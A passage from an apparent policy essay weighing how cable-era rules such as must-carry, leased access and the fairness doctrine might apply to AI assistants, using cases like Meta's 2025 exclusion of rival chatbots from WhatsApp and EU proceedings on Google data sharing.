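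The best argument for such a rule resembles the one that succeeded in 1997. If people get their news from AI answers and stop visiting a local paper's website, the paper may close, and readers who never use AI will lose it too. American courts might ask for the same two kinds of evidence: that AI companies leave out many outlets, and that those outlets suffer badly as a result.

A link alone would not help the outlets much. Dragomir (2026), in *Who Owns the Answer*, cites a study of 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults, which found that when Google showed an AI summary, people clicked a link inside it in only 1% of visits. Radsch adds that even publishers with AI licenses had lost nearly all their initial advantage in clicks by the end of 2025. A rule meant to keep local papers alive would therefore need to secure payment as well as a mention.

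An AI answer also has much less space than a cable system. A cable system with 60 channels could give 20 to local stations. If an AI answer cites six sources, a third is only two, and a city may have ten outlets that qualify. Someone would have to choose among those outlets, unless the rule made models rotate them. A government that controlled the list of qualifying outlets could use it to reward friendly ones.

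The strength of the compelled-speech objection depends on the form of the rule. A separate list of local stories beside an answer resembles an extra cable channel, and readers would probably understand that the AI company did not write the stories. Requiring a model to include an outlet's claims in its own answer is closer to telling a newspaper what to print.

Such a rule could make each model's answers more varied but different models' answers more alike. Suppose three models each cite a different set of national newspapers. If the law makes all three add the same two local papers, every user gets local reporting, but the three answers have more in common than before. Users would still gain if none of the models would have cited local papers without the rule. But the sources models cite in news answers have little to do with why they favor the same metaphors or moral advice.

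Regulators could at least check whether companies complied. Dragomir notes that regulators can already see which sources appear in answers, while full training data and the internal processes that shape a model's behavior remain largely hidden.

### Carrying rival assistants

The closest actual cases concern access to messaging services. In October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, changed the terms of WhatsApp's service for businesses. From January 2026, companies whose main product was an AI assistant could no longer offer it through that service. This excluded OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which had been available on WhatsApp, while Meta's own assistant remained.

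In December 2025 the European Commission opened a competition investigation, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while its own case continued. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it intended to impose a temporary order as well. Meta then offered to readmit rivals in Europe for 12 months for a fee.

Meta argued that the chatbots strained its systems and that people could reach them in other ways, such as through app stores. Cable opponents of must-carry made a similar argument. According to Multichannel News' *C-SPAN Urges High Court to Deep-Six Must-Carry Rules*, C-SPAN suggested a switch that would let viewers change from cable to an antenna, but the Supreme Court did not consider it a workable substitute. Meta's argument is stronger than C-SPAN's because opening another app is easier than setting up an antenna, though it is less convincing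 for people who stay with whatever assistant their messaging app provides.

The fee could determine whether access is usable in practice, as it did for leased cable channels. ChatGPT's advertising brings in less than $2 a year per free user. If a platform charged five cents per message, 40 messages would use up a year's revenue from that user. Large companies with many subscribers might pay the fee, but a small developer with an unusual model could not.

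Compelled speech is less of a problem here than with the other two kinds of rule, because WhatsApp already carries other people's messages and would not have to change what its own assistant says. The risk of political capture is also smaller. Officials would have to decide what counts as an AI assistant and what price is fair, but they would not have to judge anyone's opinions. Large rivals could still shape the terms to suit themselves.

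Access would give WhatsApp users more suppliers, but the variety they gained would depend on how much those suppliers differed. Users who wanted a direct opinion on abortion might find one by switching, since Timoneda found that companies' models handled the subject very differently. Switching would probably not help users who wanted a metaphor for time other than a river. The rule would guarantee a rival a place even if its answers were nearly the same as other suppliers', just as must-carry guaranteed a place to stations without local news.

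In January 2026 the Commission also opened proceedings to specify how Google must open Android features to rival AI services and share search data with competitors, including whether AI chatbot providers qualify for that data. Access to search data could ease the bottleneck that Stucke described and help new developers compete. But if these developers all learned from Google's data which pages to rank highly, their answers about current events might still rest on the same sources.

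### Presenting several viewpoints

A government could instead require each model to present several views on disputed questions, much as the fairness doctrine required of each station. The closest American measure is President Trump's July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It does not require models to present opposing views or regulate what companies sell to the public. Companies might still apply the government's standard to all their models if maintaining separate versions cost too much.

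The order also shows how hard it is to separate neutrality from politics, because it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models should not favor. A later administration could name a different one. China goes much further, requiring generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" (quoted in Zhang, 2024). Zhang's legal article, *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, argues that competition among chatbots, and between chatbots and other sources of information, can correct many biases without rules about content. That is plausible when the competitors differ, but if every popular chatbot leans the same way, the correction has to come from newspapers, books or other people.

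A viewpoint rule would also bring back the problem of the unique format. An answer about abortion could contrast two positions or describe ten, and a company that wanted to do the minimum would choose the two most familiar. Officials would also have to decide which questions were open. Most of the models Timoneda tested were firm about climate change, for example, and a badly drafted rule might make them give equal space to claims the evidence does not support.

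An AI company would give up very little by including a second view, compared with the broadcasting time a station lost. The legal objection is more serious. The government would be dictating the content of a company's product, and it could not rely on the scarcity of frequencies, which the Supreme Court used to justify the fairness doctrine. American courts have not settled how far the Constitution protects a model's answers, so nobody can be sure that such a rule would survive.

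Even a successful rule could make competing models more alike. If a law required them all to give the same two-sided summary of the abortion debate, people who use only one chatbot would see more views than before, but people who want a direct opinion could no longer get one by switching to another.

A prominence rule would interfere less. It could require a chatbot to display a notice beside its default answer saying that the user can ask for one based on different values. Each company would decide which alternatives to offer. The notice could help people who would never have thought to ask for a religious answer. It would help less if someone wanted an original metaphor, because users can change the values in a model's answers more easily than they can widen its range of ideas.
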